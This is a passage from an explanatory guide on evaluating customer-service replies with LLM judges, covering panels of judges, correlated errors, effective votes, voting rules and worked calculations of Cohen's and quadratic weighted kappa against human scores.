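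A majority vote suits yes-or-no decisions about single replies, such as which ones to rewrite, but it can shift the overall pass rate. If 100 borderline replies each pass 60% of the time, single calls will pass about 60 of them, and majorities of eleven will pass about 75. Sensitivity and specificity measured with single calls therefore don't apply to majority votes, so when the shop compares the judge with people, it should use the same number of repeats as it does when scoring replies.

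For pairwise comparisons, the shop should show the answers in each order half of the time, so that a judge that only follows position produces an even split, which counts as a tie. The shop also needs to decide in advance how uneven a split must be to count as a preference. A judge choosing between two answers at random would split ten comparisons at least 8 to 2 about 11% of the time, and at least 9 to 1 about 2% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, only a 9 to 1 or 10 to 0 result shows a steady preference. With four comparisons, even 4 to 0 is not enough, because it would happen by chance 12.5% of the time.

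The rule for combining verdicts from the two orders also affects how stable the results look. Yorke's setup judged each pair once in each order and counted a slight preference in one order and a tie in the other as a win. Counting these cases as ties reduced the share of outcomes that changed on a rerun from 21.2% to 19.3%.

Whatever rule it uses, the shop has to make sure the provider isn't returning stored responses, since these would make the judge look perfectly stable.

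Whether two assistants count as tied overall also depends on which questions the shop happened to ask. *Pinned and Still Unstable* recommends drawing many random samples of the questions, with replacement, and keeping both assistants' scores for each question together. If the leading assistant stays ahead in fewer than 97.5% of the samples, the shop should report a tie.

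## Combining several different judges

Running the same judge again can't remove an error it makes every time, but a different judge may not make that error. The shop could therefore have three different models judge each refund reply and take the majority verdict. How much this helps depends on how often the models are wrong about the same replies.

### The case for a panel

The argument for panels goes back to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is right more often than wrong, and the voters make their errors independently, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. By the majority formula for repeated calls, the majority of three independent judges that are each right 80% of the time would be right 90% of the time. With five such judges the figure would be 94%, and with nine it would be 98%.

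Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, made the case for LLM judges. They combined three small models from different companies and compared them with GPT-4, then the usual judge. On three sets of factual questions, each judge decided whether an answer contained the reference answer, and the panel took the most common verdict. These are the agreements with human verdicts after correction for chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect):

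| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost less than a seventh as much. The gap between its accuracy scores and the human ones also varied less across the graded models, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

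But the panel was barely better than its best member on two datasets, and slightly worse on HotpotQA. Part of GPT-4's deficit also came from the prompt, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. The study is therefore good evidence that three cheap judges could replace an expensive one in 2024, but weaker evidence that a panel judges better than its best member.

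### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Suppose two judges each give a wrong verdict on 100 of the shop's 1,000 replies. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10 replies. If both are wrong on 40, the correlation of their errors is

$$\phi = \frac{p_{12} - p_1 p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}} = \frac{0.04 - 0.01}{0.09} \approx 0.33$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two judges' error rates, and $p_{12}$ is the share of replies on which both are wrong. A correlation of 0 means the errors overlap only by chance, and 1 means the judges are wrong on exactly the same replies.

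For $k$ judges with an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, a formula from survey statistics gives the number of effective votes:

$$\text{effective votes} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

This is the number of independent judges whose average would be as precise as the average of the $k$ correlated ones. It equals $k$ when $\bar\phi$ is 0 and falls to 1 when $\bar\phi$ is 1. If the average correlation stays the same, adding judges can't raise this number above $1/\bar\phi$.

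Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task, from a dataset called MNLI, was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and their most common label counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391:

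$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

Nine judges were therefore worth about two independent ones. Five of them were worth 1.96 independent votes on average, and adding more judges with this correlation cannot raise the total above $1/0.391 \approx 2.56$.

Kohli also estimated how accurate the panel would have been if the errors had been independent. The procedure was:

1. Sort the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them.
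2. Measure how often each judge confuses one label with another in each group.
3. Simulate 10,000 votes per item, drawing each judge's verdict separately from those rates.

The grouping matters because hard items would produce some shared errors even among unrelated judges. Kohli repeated the study on two similar datasets, SNLI and AlphaNLI, and on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers. These are the results, with accuracy in percent:

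| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes from nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Majority vote if errors were independent | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

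The real panel scored 7 to 22 points lower than a panel with independent errors would have. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02%. The shop therefore can't treat a unanimous verdict as almost certainly correct.

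Some of these errors are debatable. Only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items had at least 80% agreement among annotators, so a judge can be "wrong" by siding with a large minority of people. But even on those 179 items the panel was worth only 2.67 votes, and on RewardBench, which has definite right answers, it was worth 1.99. Kohli notes that all four tasks ask for a short label, and that correlations may differ when judges evaluate open-ended answers. The shop's judges also return only yes or no, but they judge a whole reply, so the shop should measure its own judges' correlation.

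A bigger panel probably won't help much either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges on the same three language datasets and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. The panel reproduced the full spread of human labels as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. By that measure, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 4 people.

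The number of effective votes doesn't measure the judges' accuracy. Three judges that guess at random make independent errors, so they count as three full votes, but their majority verdict is no better than a guess. The shop also needs to check the panel's accuracy.

### Different models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well. Still, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9%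 of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models. This makes it harder to assemble a panel of accurate judges that make different errors. In Kohli's study, each of the three pairs of judges with the highest error correlations combined models from different families. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes.

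A different kind of model may not solve this either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared LLM judges with Jev and Perplexity's Decider, two models that return probabilities and no text. On Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with graded scales, three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, compared with the 50.3% expected from their general answering patterns. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Many of these labels are again debatable, since the human raters were unanimous on only 10 of the 72 Jev errors with several ratings.

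Han and Kim (2026) found a clearer case when testing their judges in *Agreement Without Alignment*. One medical criterion passes a response only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a response that only asked for more information. Haiku correctly explained that such a response should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. A negatively worded criterion can evidently lead judges from different companies to make the same mistake, and rewording it would help more than adding a third judge.

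It can help to choose panel members for their differences as well as their accuracy. Li and colleagues tried every possible panel of five and seven judges on four datasets. In every case, they could improve on the panel of individually most accurate judges by replacing one or two members, which raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made the errors more varied. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd on their own. These gains are small, and the researchers picked and scored the panels on the same items, so the shop should test any such choice on new replies.

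### Weights and voting rules

If some judges are better than others, giving them more weight seems sensible. The Dawid-Skene method, from 1979, estimates the weights without any human labels:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate from those verdicts how often each judge confuses one label with another.
3. Work out the most probable label for each item again, relying more on the judges that seem reliable.
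4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels stop changing.

The method assumes that judges' errors are independent given the true label. If five of nine judges share a mistake, it can rate those five as reliable and give less weight to the judges that were right. In Kohli's test it did worse than a plain majority on MNLI and slightly better on AlphaNLI, where it closed about a tenth of the gap to independent voting. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires human labels, changed almost nothing. Favouring judges with less correlated errors raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. A plain majority is a reasonable default, because no weighting can recover information that none of the judges has.

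The shop can also change how many votes a reply needs. Take three judges like the one in the first section, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 75%. If their errors were independent, the results would be:

| A reply passes if | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| a single judge passes it | 95% | 75% |
| at least two of three pass it | 99% | 84% |
| all three pass it | 86% | 98% |

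*Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies the unanimous rule for database queries written by language models, where accepting a faulty query can be worse than rejecting a good one. The rule would also suit the shop if it sends approved replies to customers without further review. Correlated errors bring the figures in the last two rows closer to those in the first, so the real specificity would be below 98%.

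When judges score on a scale, there may be no majority, whereas a mean or median always gives the answer a score. Han and Kim's five judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, and on 306 of 1,280 ratings no three of them gave the same score. Where a majority existed, it had a rank correlation of 0.550 with expert scores, compared with 0.501 for the mean over all the ratings. This doesn't show that the majority is the better rule, because the 0.550 leaves out the ratings with no majority, which were probably the hardest.

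With an even number of judges, the median may also fall between two grades, a problem that an odd number avoids. In the comparison with decision models, a four-judge panel split evenly on 7% to 23% of the verdicts, depending on the dataset. On one set of essays, taking the higher middle grade instead of the lower one improved accuracy by about 7 points.

### The average judge and the best judge

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) tested a panel of judges on replies to people with symptoms of psychosis. Four chat models each answered 16 messages based on clinical case descriptions. Each judge then gave 448 verdicts by answering seven yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it validated a delusion. Two people answered the same questions and settled their disagreements by discussion.

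Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.75 with the human consensus, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56. The majority vote of the three had a kappa of 0.74, clearly above their average of 0.66 and about the same as Gemini's. The 0.01 difference from Gemini is too small to be meaningful with only 16 messages. The human raters had no clinical training. The panel's kappa ranged from 0.97 on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help to 0.34 on whether it embellished a delusion.

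Kohli's MNLI results have the same pattern. The nine judges averaged 67.5%, the panel reached 72.0% and the best judge 71.8%.

For averaged scores, this follows from an identity. If $x_i$ is judge $i$'s score, $\bar x$ the panel's mean and $h$ the human score, then

$$(\bar x - h)^2 = \text{average of } (x_i - h)^2 - \text{average of } (x_i - \bar x)^2$$

If a panel's score is the mean of its judges' scores, its squared error equals the judges' average squared error minus the variance of their scores, so it can never be larger than that average. Suppose people give a reply 60 points out of 100 and three judges give it 58, 50 and 42. The judges' squared errors are 4, 100 and 324, which average about 143. The mean score is 50, so the panel's squared error is 100. This is lower than the judges' average but much higher than the first judge's error, because the other two scores pull the mean down.

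A majority vote can be less accurate than its best judge. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 70% of the time, with independent errors. The two weaker judges wrongly overrule the best one on 8.1% of replies ($0.9 \times 0.3^2$) and correct it on only 4.9% ($0.1 \times 0.7^2$). The majority is therefore right 86.8% of the time, which is above the judges' average of 76.7% but below the best judge's 90%. Under Condorcet's theorem, adding judges helps when they are all equally accurate, but here the two added judges are less accurate than the first.

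A vote can be less accurate than the average judge. In the comparison with decision models, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave learners' essays the same grade as the human 30% of the time, and two other LLM judges did so 14% and 15% of the time. The median of the three matched the human grade about 17% of the time, below their average of 20%, because all three tended to grade too low and the median often excluded the closest grade. Across all nine datasets, the median of the three LLM judges was never significantly more accurate than the best judge, and it was significantly less accurate on three. That comparison slightly favours the best judge, because the study used the same verdicts to determine which judge was best.

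However, the shop doesn't know in advance which judge is best. Qwen3-32B was the best on MNLI, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on RewardBench. Finding out takes human labels, and a small sample may give the wrong answer. On 100 labelled replies, a judge that is right 80% of the time could easily score between 72% and 88%. If the shop picked one of the three judges in the voting example at random, its expected accuracy would be 76.7%, compared with 86.8% for the panel. With several hundred labelled replies, it could compare the panel with each member and use a single judge if that judge is clearly better.

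### Dividing twelve calls among judges

Suppose the shop can afford twelve calls per answer. It could ask one judge twelve times, twelve judges once each, or something in between. Sunkavalli's essay study has the data to compare these choices, because each of the 12 judges scored each of the 977 Brazilian essays three times. No score is missing from the resulting 35,172, so the study could separate the sources of variation in them:

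| Source | Variance | Share | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, including its topic | 14,552 | 60.2% | some essays get higher scores from the judges in general |
| Judge | 4,048 | 16.7% | some judges are harsher on all essays |
| Judge and topic | 245 | 1.0% | a judge is harsher on one topic than on others |
| Judge and essay | 3,471 | 14.3% | a judge rates one essay unusually high or low |
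| Repeat | 1,877 | 7.8% | the same judge scores the same essay differently |

The essay row is what the scores are supposed to measure, and the other rows are error. More repeats reduce only the last row, while more judges reduce all four error rows. With $m$ judges and $r$ repeats each, the standard deviation of the error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4048 + 245 + 3471}{m} + \frac{1877}{m\,r}}$$

For three judges with four repeats each, this is $\sqrt{2588 + 156} \approx 52$ points on the 0 to 1,000 scale. The last column of the next table leaves out the judges' general harshness (the 4,048). It applies when the shop only wants to compare answers scored by the same judges, since a constant offset doesn't change the differences between the answers' scores.

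| Calls per essay | Error of the score | Error without general harshness |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, once | 98 points | 75 points |
| One judge, 12 times | 89 points | 62 points |
| 3 judges, 4 times each | 52 points | 37 points |
| 6 judges, twice each | 38 points | 28 points |
| 12 judges, once each | 28 points | 22 points |

Adding eleven calls to other judges reduces the error by 70 points, compared with 9 points for eleven more calls to the same judge. Repeated calls to the same judge might help even less at temperature zero, because the study's temperature of 0.7 caused between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeats, depending on the judge.

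The calculation treats the 12 judges as a random sample from a larger pool of similar judges and measures error relative to that pool's average score, which may differ from human scores. In this study, the 12 judges averaged about 88 points below the human scores. Adding more judges of the same kind would not remove that offset, and correcting it requires answers that people have scored.

This also explains why 12 judges look so useful here when nine were worth only two votes in Kohli's study. Kohli measured errors against human labels, so mistakes that the judges share count against the panel. In Sunkavalli's breakdown, if all the judges overrate the same essay, the excess counts as part of that essay's quality. The 28-point figure therefore measures how closely another 12 similar judges would reproduce the score. With three repeats each, the individual judges were typically 165 to 243 points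 away from the human scores, and splitting the calls among them removes only the part of that error that varies from judge to judge.

Every judge on the panel should also score every answer. Three of Sunkavalli's judges scored 30 points above the human average, 56 below it and 189 below it, so their mean is about 72 points too low. If the harshest judge fails to return a score for an essay, the mean of the other two is only 13 points too low, and the essay gains about 59 points just because a score is missing. The shop should repeat the failed call or leave the answer unscored until all the scores are in.

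### Clearer rubrics and shared misreadings

When judges disagree, the criterion may be unclear. Suppose the shop asks whether a reply "explains the decision", and one judge accepts any reply that names the policy section while another accepts only replies that give a reason in plain words. Rewriting the criterion should make the two judges agree more often. Han and Kim tested whether it also makes them agree more often with people.

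The researchers used five judges from three companies, and three of the judges were Claude models. A language model first split each rubric into small clauses. The judges applied these to a set of practice items, and Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the clauses they disagreed on most, without seeing any human scores. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other, randomly chosen clauses. The judges then scored new items with each version of the rubric.

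On news summaries, the targeted rewriting raised the judges' agreement with one another from 0.577 to 0.646 (Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The random rewriting left it at 0.572, so the gain came from choosing the disputed clauses. But agreement with the experts' ratings didn't detectably change. The rank correlation moved by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021).

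The random rewriting led to slightly higher agreement with people than the targeted version (0.516 against 0.494), though this difference could be chance. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard the researchers had set in advance. The medical test was weak because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of its items. The model that rewrote the clauses belongs to the same family as three of the judges, which may have made its wording easier for them to agree on.

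Han and Kim explain that an unclear clause has several possible readings, and rewriting it leads all the judges to use the same one. Without human labels, that reading may not be the one people intended. For example, if the shop's criterion became "names the part of the policy that the decision rests on", all the judges would pass the reply that tells the customer only that the claim is "partially approved under section 4.2". Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to the human raters to decide what those clauses should say.

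## Computing quadratic kappa against human scores

Judges that agree with one another can still disagree with people, so the shop has to compare its judge's scores with human scores for the same replies. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of replies on which the judge and the human give the same verdict. The clarity judge in the first section agreed with people on 760 clear and 150 unclear replies out of 1,000, so its raw agreement is 91%.

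That sounds better than it is. People found 80% of the replies clear, so a program that passed every reply would have a raw agreement of 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance matches:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge kept its overall pass rate but assigned its passes at random. The judge passes 81% of the replies and people pass 80%, so by chance both would pass 64.8% of them and both would fail 3.8%. Therefore $p_e$ is 0.686, and kappa is $(0.910 - 0.686)/(1 - 0.686) \approx 0.71$. The program that passes everything has a kappa of exactly 0, and a negative kappa means less agreement than expected by chance.

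### Working a table by hand

On a scale from 1 to 5, this formula counts a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Quadratic kappa instead counts each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of one step counts 1, two steps count 4 and four steps count 16:

$$\kappa_q = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,e_{ij}}$$

$o_{ij}$ is the number of answers with human score $i$ and judge score $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the number that chance would put there.

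Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, give a real table that is small enough to work by hand. Two experts classified 33 recordings of babies' heart rates during birth as normal (1), suspicious (2) or pathological (3). Both raters are human, but the calculation is the same when one of them is an LLM judge. The numbers in brackets are the counts expected by chance:

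| | Expert 2: 1 | Expert 2: 2 | Expert 2: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1: 1 | 10 (4.2) | 4 (4.7) | 0 (5.1) | 14 |
| Expert 1: 2 | 0 (3.9) | 7 (4.3) | 6 (4.7) | 13 |
| Expert 1: 3 | 0 (1.8) | 0 (2.0) | 6 (2.2) | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 11 | 12 | 33 |

1. For each expected count, multiply the row total by the column total and divide by 33. The top left cell gets $14 \times 10/33 \approx 4.2$.
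2. Add up the observed disagreement. Ten recordings are one step apart and none are two steps apart, so the sum is 10.
3. Add up the expected disagreement. Chance would put about 15.3 recordings one step apart and 6.9 two steps apart, which gives $15.3 + 4 \times 6.9 \approx 43$.
4. Quadratic kappa is $1 - 10/43 \approx 0.77$.

Unweighted kappa for the same table is 0.55.

### The identity behind the formula

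Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, show that the table isn't necessary. Divided by the number of answers, the top of the fraction is the mean squared difference between the paired scores. The bottom is the mean squared difference after someone has shuffled the judge's scores, so that each human score meets a random judge score. For two unrelated scores, that is the sum of their variances and the squared difference of their means. So

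$$\kappa_q = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared difference}}{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_J^2 + (\mu_H - \mu_J)^2}$$

where $\mu_H$ and $\mu_J$ are the average human and judge scores, and $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_J$ are their standard deviations (dividing by the number of answers, not by one less). In the heart-rate example, the variances are 0.55 and 0.66, the squared difference of the means is 0.09, and the mean squared difference is 0.30. That gives $1 - 0.30/1.30 \approx 0.77$ again.

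The identity also shows how kappa relates to the Pearson correlation $r$. For paired scores, the mean squared difference equals the denominator minus $2r\sigma_H\sigma_J$, which gives

$$\kappa_q = \frac{2r\,\sigma_H\sigma_J}{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_J^2 + (\mu_H - \mu_J)^2}$$

Since $(\sigma_H - \sigma_J)^2$ can't be negative, $\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_J^2$ is at least $2\sigma_H\sigma_J$. Quadratic kappa therefore can't exceed the correlation when the correlation is positive, and the two are equal only when both sets of scores have the same mean and standard deviation.

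The identity lets the shop use fractional scores, such as the mean of three human ratings or of five repeats. It also avoids a problem with some software, which numbers only the categories that occur in the data and so would treat 2 and 4 as neighbours if nobody gave a 3. Both versions of the formula assume that all steps on the scale are equally large, but the step from an incomprehensible reply to an awkward one may matter much more to a customer than the step from good to excellent.

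### Three judges with different kappas

Suppose people and a judge score the shop's explanations on a scale, in three different situations. The typical difference here is the root mean square (RMS), the square root of the mean squared difference:

| | Both standard deviations | Judge's average | Correlation | Typical difference | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | same as people's | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
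| B | 1 | one point lower | 0.8 | 1.18 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.5 | same as people's | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.20 |

In case A, the mean squared difference is $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, and kappa is $1 - 0.4/2 = 0.80$.

The judge in case B orders the replies exactly as the judge in case A does, but scores each one a point lower. This adds 1 to both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction, so kappa falls to $1 - 1.4/3 \approx 0.53$ while the correlation stays at 0.8. Adding one point to each of the judge's scores would bring kappa back to 0.80.

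Severity of this kind matters a lot for the Brazilian essays in Sunkavalli's study, where the harshest judge averaged 189 points below the human scores. If that judge's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with the human scores, and both sets had a standard deviation of 142 points (about what the study's variance figures suggest for a single judge), quadratic kappa would be 0.27. Without the offset, it would be 0.50.

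Case C has the same typical difference as case A, but its kappa is only 0.20. As with the reliability of repeated scores, the same error lowers kappa more when the replies differ less in quality. If the shop improved its assistant until nearly every reply was good, the judge's kappa could drop like this without its errors getting any larger. Vanbelle and colleagues therefore separate agreement (how close the scores are) from reliability (how well the scores distinguish the items). Quadratic kappa measures reliability. In all but very small samples, it is practically the same as an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items.

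A high kappa doesn't require any exact matches. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 2 and a judge always scores one point lower than the human, kappa is $1 - 1/9 \approx 0.89$.

The judge with the highest kappa also doesn't always have the smallest errors. Vaughn and Justice found that the linear prediction that maximises kappa is the ordinary least-squares prediction stretched by a factor of one over kappa. Suppose the human scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation is 0.5. A judge with the same mean and spread has a kappa of 0.50 and a typical difference of 1 point. If the shop moves all the judge's scores halfway towards the average, the typical difference falls to 0.87 points, but kappa also falls, to 0.40. Giving every reply the average human score would bring the typical difference back to 1 point, with a kappa of 0. Expected scores and panel means tend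 to bunch towards the middle in this way, so they can have a lower kappa than single verdicts while being closer to the human scores.

### When nearly every answer gets the same score

The effect in case C becomes extreme when almost all the scores are identical. In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), two tax-law experts rated a language model's summaries of Italian court decisions. Quadratic kappa for the summaries' form was −0.11, even though the experts gave the same score out of 5 in 78.6% of 28 cases and never differed by more than a point.

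The published averages and agreement rates fit the following scores. Both experts gave 22 summaries a 5. On the other six, one expert gave a 5 and the other a 4, with the first expert giving the lower score four times and the second twice. If each expert had assigned the same number of 4s and 5s at random, they would have matched on about 22.6 summaries on average. Kappa is slightly negative because they matched on only 22.

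Such a value is also very unstable. If the experts had given the same number of 4s but had both given a 4 to one of the summaries, kappa would have been 0.26 instead of −0.11. On another question, whether each legal issue was neither too broad nor too narrow, the experts matched less often (64.3%) but had a much higher kappa, 0.48, because their scores varied more. On the stated outcome of each issue, both experts gave only 5s, so the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined.

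Piccioli and colleagues conclude that kappa is not informative on its own in this situation. That is fair if the question is whether the summaries are well written, since both experts clearly thought they were. But the low kappa would be a useful warning to someone using one expert's scores to choose which summaries to rewrite, because the other expert would have chosen different ones.

A badly arranged test set can cause the same problem. RewardBench's standard loading code always puts the better answer of each pair first, so the correct verdict is always "the first one" and kappa is 0 for every judge, however accurate. Norman and colleagues had to randomise the order to get meaningful values.

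The shop could also raise its kappa by adding some terrible replies to the set that people score. This would be reasonable if the shop wanted to know whether the judge can spot terrible replies, but the new kappa would not measure how well the judge scores ordinary ones.

### Choosing the weights

The square is only one possible penalty. van Oest (2023), in *The Dependence of Chance-Corrected Weighted Agreement Coefficients on the Power Parameter*, describes the common choices with a single number $\gamma$:

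$$\text{penalty} = |i-j|^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 2$ this is quadratic kappa, with $\gamma = 1$ it is linear kappa, and as $\gamma$ approaches 0 it becomes unweighted kappa. The choice can change the result a lot. The table compares the heart-rate recordings with a set of seven ratings from Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, where two raters judged how ready various methods of governing AI systems are for use:

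| Weights | 33 heart-rate recordings | Seven governance ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Linear | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Quadratic | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Ansari's raters used a four-point scale. They agreed on five methods and differed by one point on the other two. In one set of scores that reproduces the unweighted and quadratic values, both raters give four methods a 1 and one method a 2, and the first rater gives the remaining two methods a 2 while the second gives them a 3. The linear value of 0.63 is calculated from these scores.

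Kappa rises down both columns because all the observed disagreements were one step apart, while chance would also have produced some two-step gaps. Squaring gives a two-step gap four times the weight of a one-step gap, so it raises the expected disagreement but not the observed disagreement. Most real data show the same rise. In 27 of the 31 published data sets that van Oest examined, the coefficient increased with $\gamma$ around linear weights, and an earlier review found quadratic kappa above linear kappa in 19 of 20 tables.

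This makes it tempting to choose the weights after seeing the results, so van Oest advises choosing them before collecting the data. Quadratic weights are appropriate if only large disagreements do harm. If even small ones are serious, $\gamma$ should be smaller. Linear weights are a sensible default. For the shop, quadratic weights would suit a clarity score if giving a reply a 4 instead of a 5 hardly matters but giving an incomprehensible reply a 5 is a serious error.

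Sample size can matter as much as the weights. In the reconstructed governance ratings, changing one of the two disagreements to an agreement would raise quadratic kappa from 0.74 to 0.82. Even with 33 recordings and a third expert, Vanbelle and colleagues got a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 to 0.82 around an average quadratic kappa of 0.70.

### More categories, and the middle one

Quadratic kappa also tends to be higher on scales with more categories. Suppose the human and judge scores in case A follow bell curves, and the shop converts both to pass or fail, with the average as the pass mark. The two verdicts would match on 79.5% of the replies, and kappa would be 0.59 instead of 0.80. The judge is no worse, but the pass mark now separates many replies whose scores were close together and discards the differences between the others. Every weighting gives the same kappa when there are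 only two categories, but van Oest notes that kappa often becomes more sensitive to the choice of weights as the number of categories grows. A kappa from a three-point scale is therefore not directly comparable with one from a ten-point scale.

Warrens (2012), in *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*, found a stranger effect on scales with an odd number of categories. If one rater uses the scale symmetrically, with as many 1s as 5s and as many 2s as 4s, quadratic kappa doesn't depend at all on how often both raters choose the middle category. He gives three tables on a three-point scale that differ only in that number:

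| Both chose the middle category | Exact agreement | Linear kappa | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 times | 44.8% | 0.344 | 0.500 |
| 21 times | 68.0% | 0.477 | 0.500 |
| 71 times | 84.0% | 0.541 | 0.500 |

The identity implies that when one rater's average is exactly the middle score, the denominator is the sum of the two raters' average squared distances from the middle. An extra answer that both raters score in the middle adds nothing to the squared distances or to the squared differences between the raters. It only increases the number of answers, which shrinks the numerator and denominator by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

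Warrens considers this a defect and recommends linear kappa for reporting a single number. Quadratic kappa is also defensible, since 71 replies that both raters call average don't show whether the judge can tell a good reply from a bad one. But a team that wants the score to reflect agreement on ordinary replies should use linear weights or report exact agreement alongside quadratic kappa.

### Raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges

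Norman and colleagues compared raw agreement with unweighted kappa for 21 judges on three sets of paired answers. The gap was large on one of them:

| | Average gap between raw agreement and kappa | Range of kappas |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 38.6 points | 0.376–0.511 |
| JudgeBench | 23.7 points | 0.271–0.875 |
| RewardBench | 10.2 points | 0.616–0.898 |

Here, a kappa of 0.50 counts as 50 points. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, with a raw agreement of 84.9%.

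On RewardBench, the gap between raw agreement and kappa is close to what the formula gives. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is twice the raw agreement minus 1. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the labels 94.3% of the time, so its kappa should be about 0.89. The reported value was 0.879.

The gap on MT-Bench is too large for this explanation. Its verdicts can be a win for either answer or a tie, and the paper assumes a chance agreement of about one third. A raw agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of 0.775, but the paper reports roughly 0.48 for such a judge. The gap is probably this large because the raw agreement leaves out all pairs that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them.

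Ties could account for most of the gap. Suppose people call 250 of 1,000 pairs a tie and divide their other preferences evenly between the two positions. A judge that never declares a tie picks the preferred answer in 85% of the remaining 750 pairs, so its raw agreement is 85% without ties but only 64% over all 1,000 pairs. Chance agreement over all pairs is 37.5%, which gives a kappa of 0.42. The 38.6-point gap is therefore not purely a correction for chance agreement, and anyone who reports both measures should compute them on the same answers.

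The judges' ranking also changed between sets. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench (0.465) but the second-lowest on JudgeBench (0.283), where labels reflect objective correctness instead of people's preferences. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least one set of each kind. A good kappa on a public benchmark is a weak substitute for testing the judge on the shop's own refund replies.

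### When another measure is better

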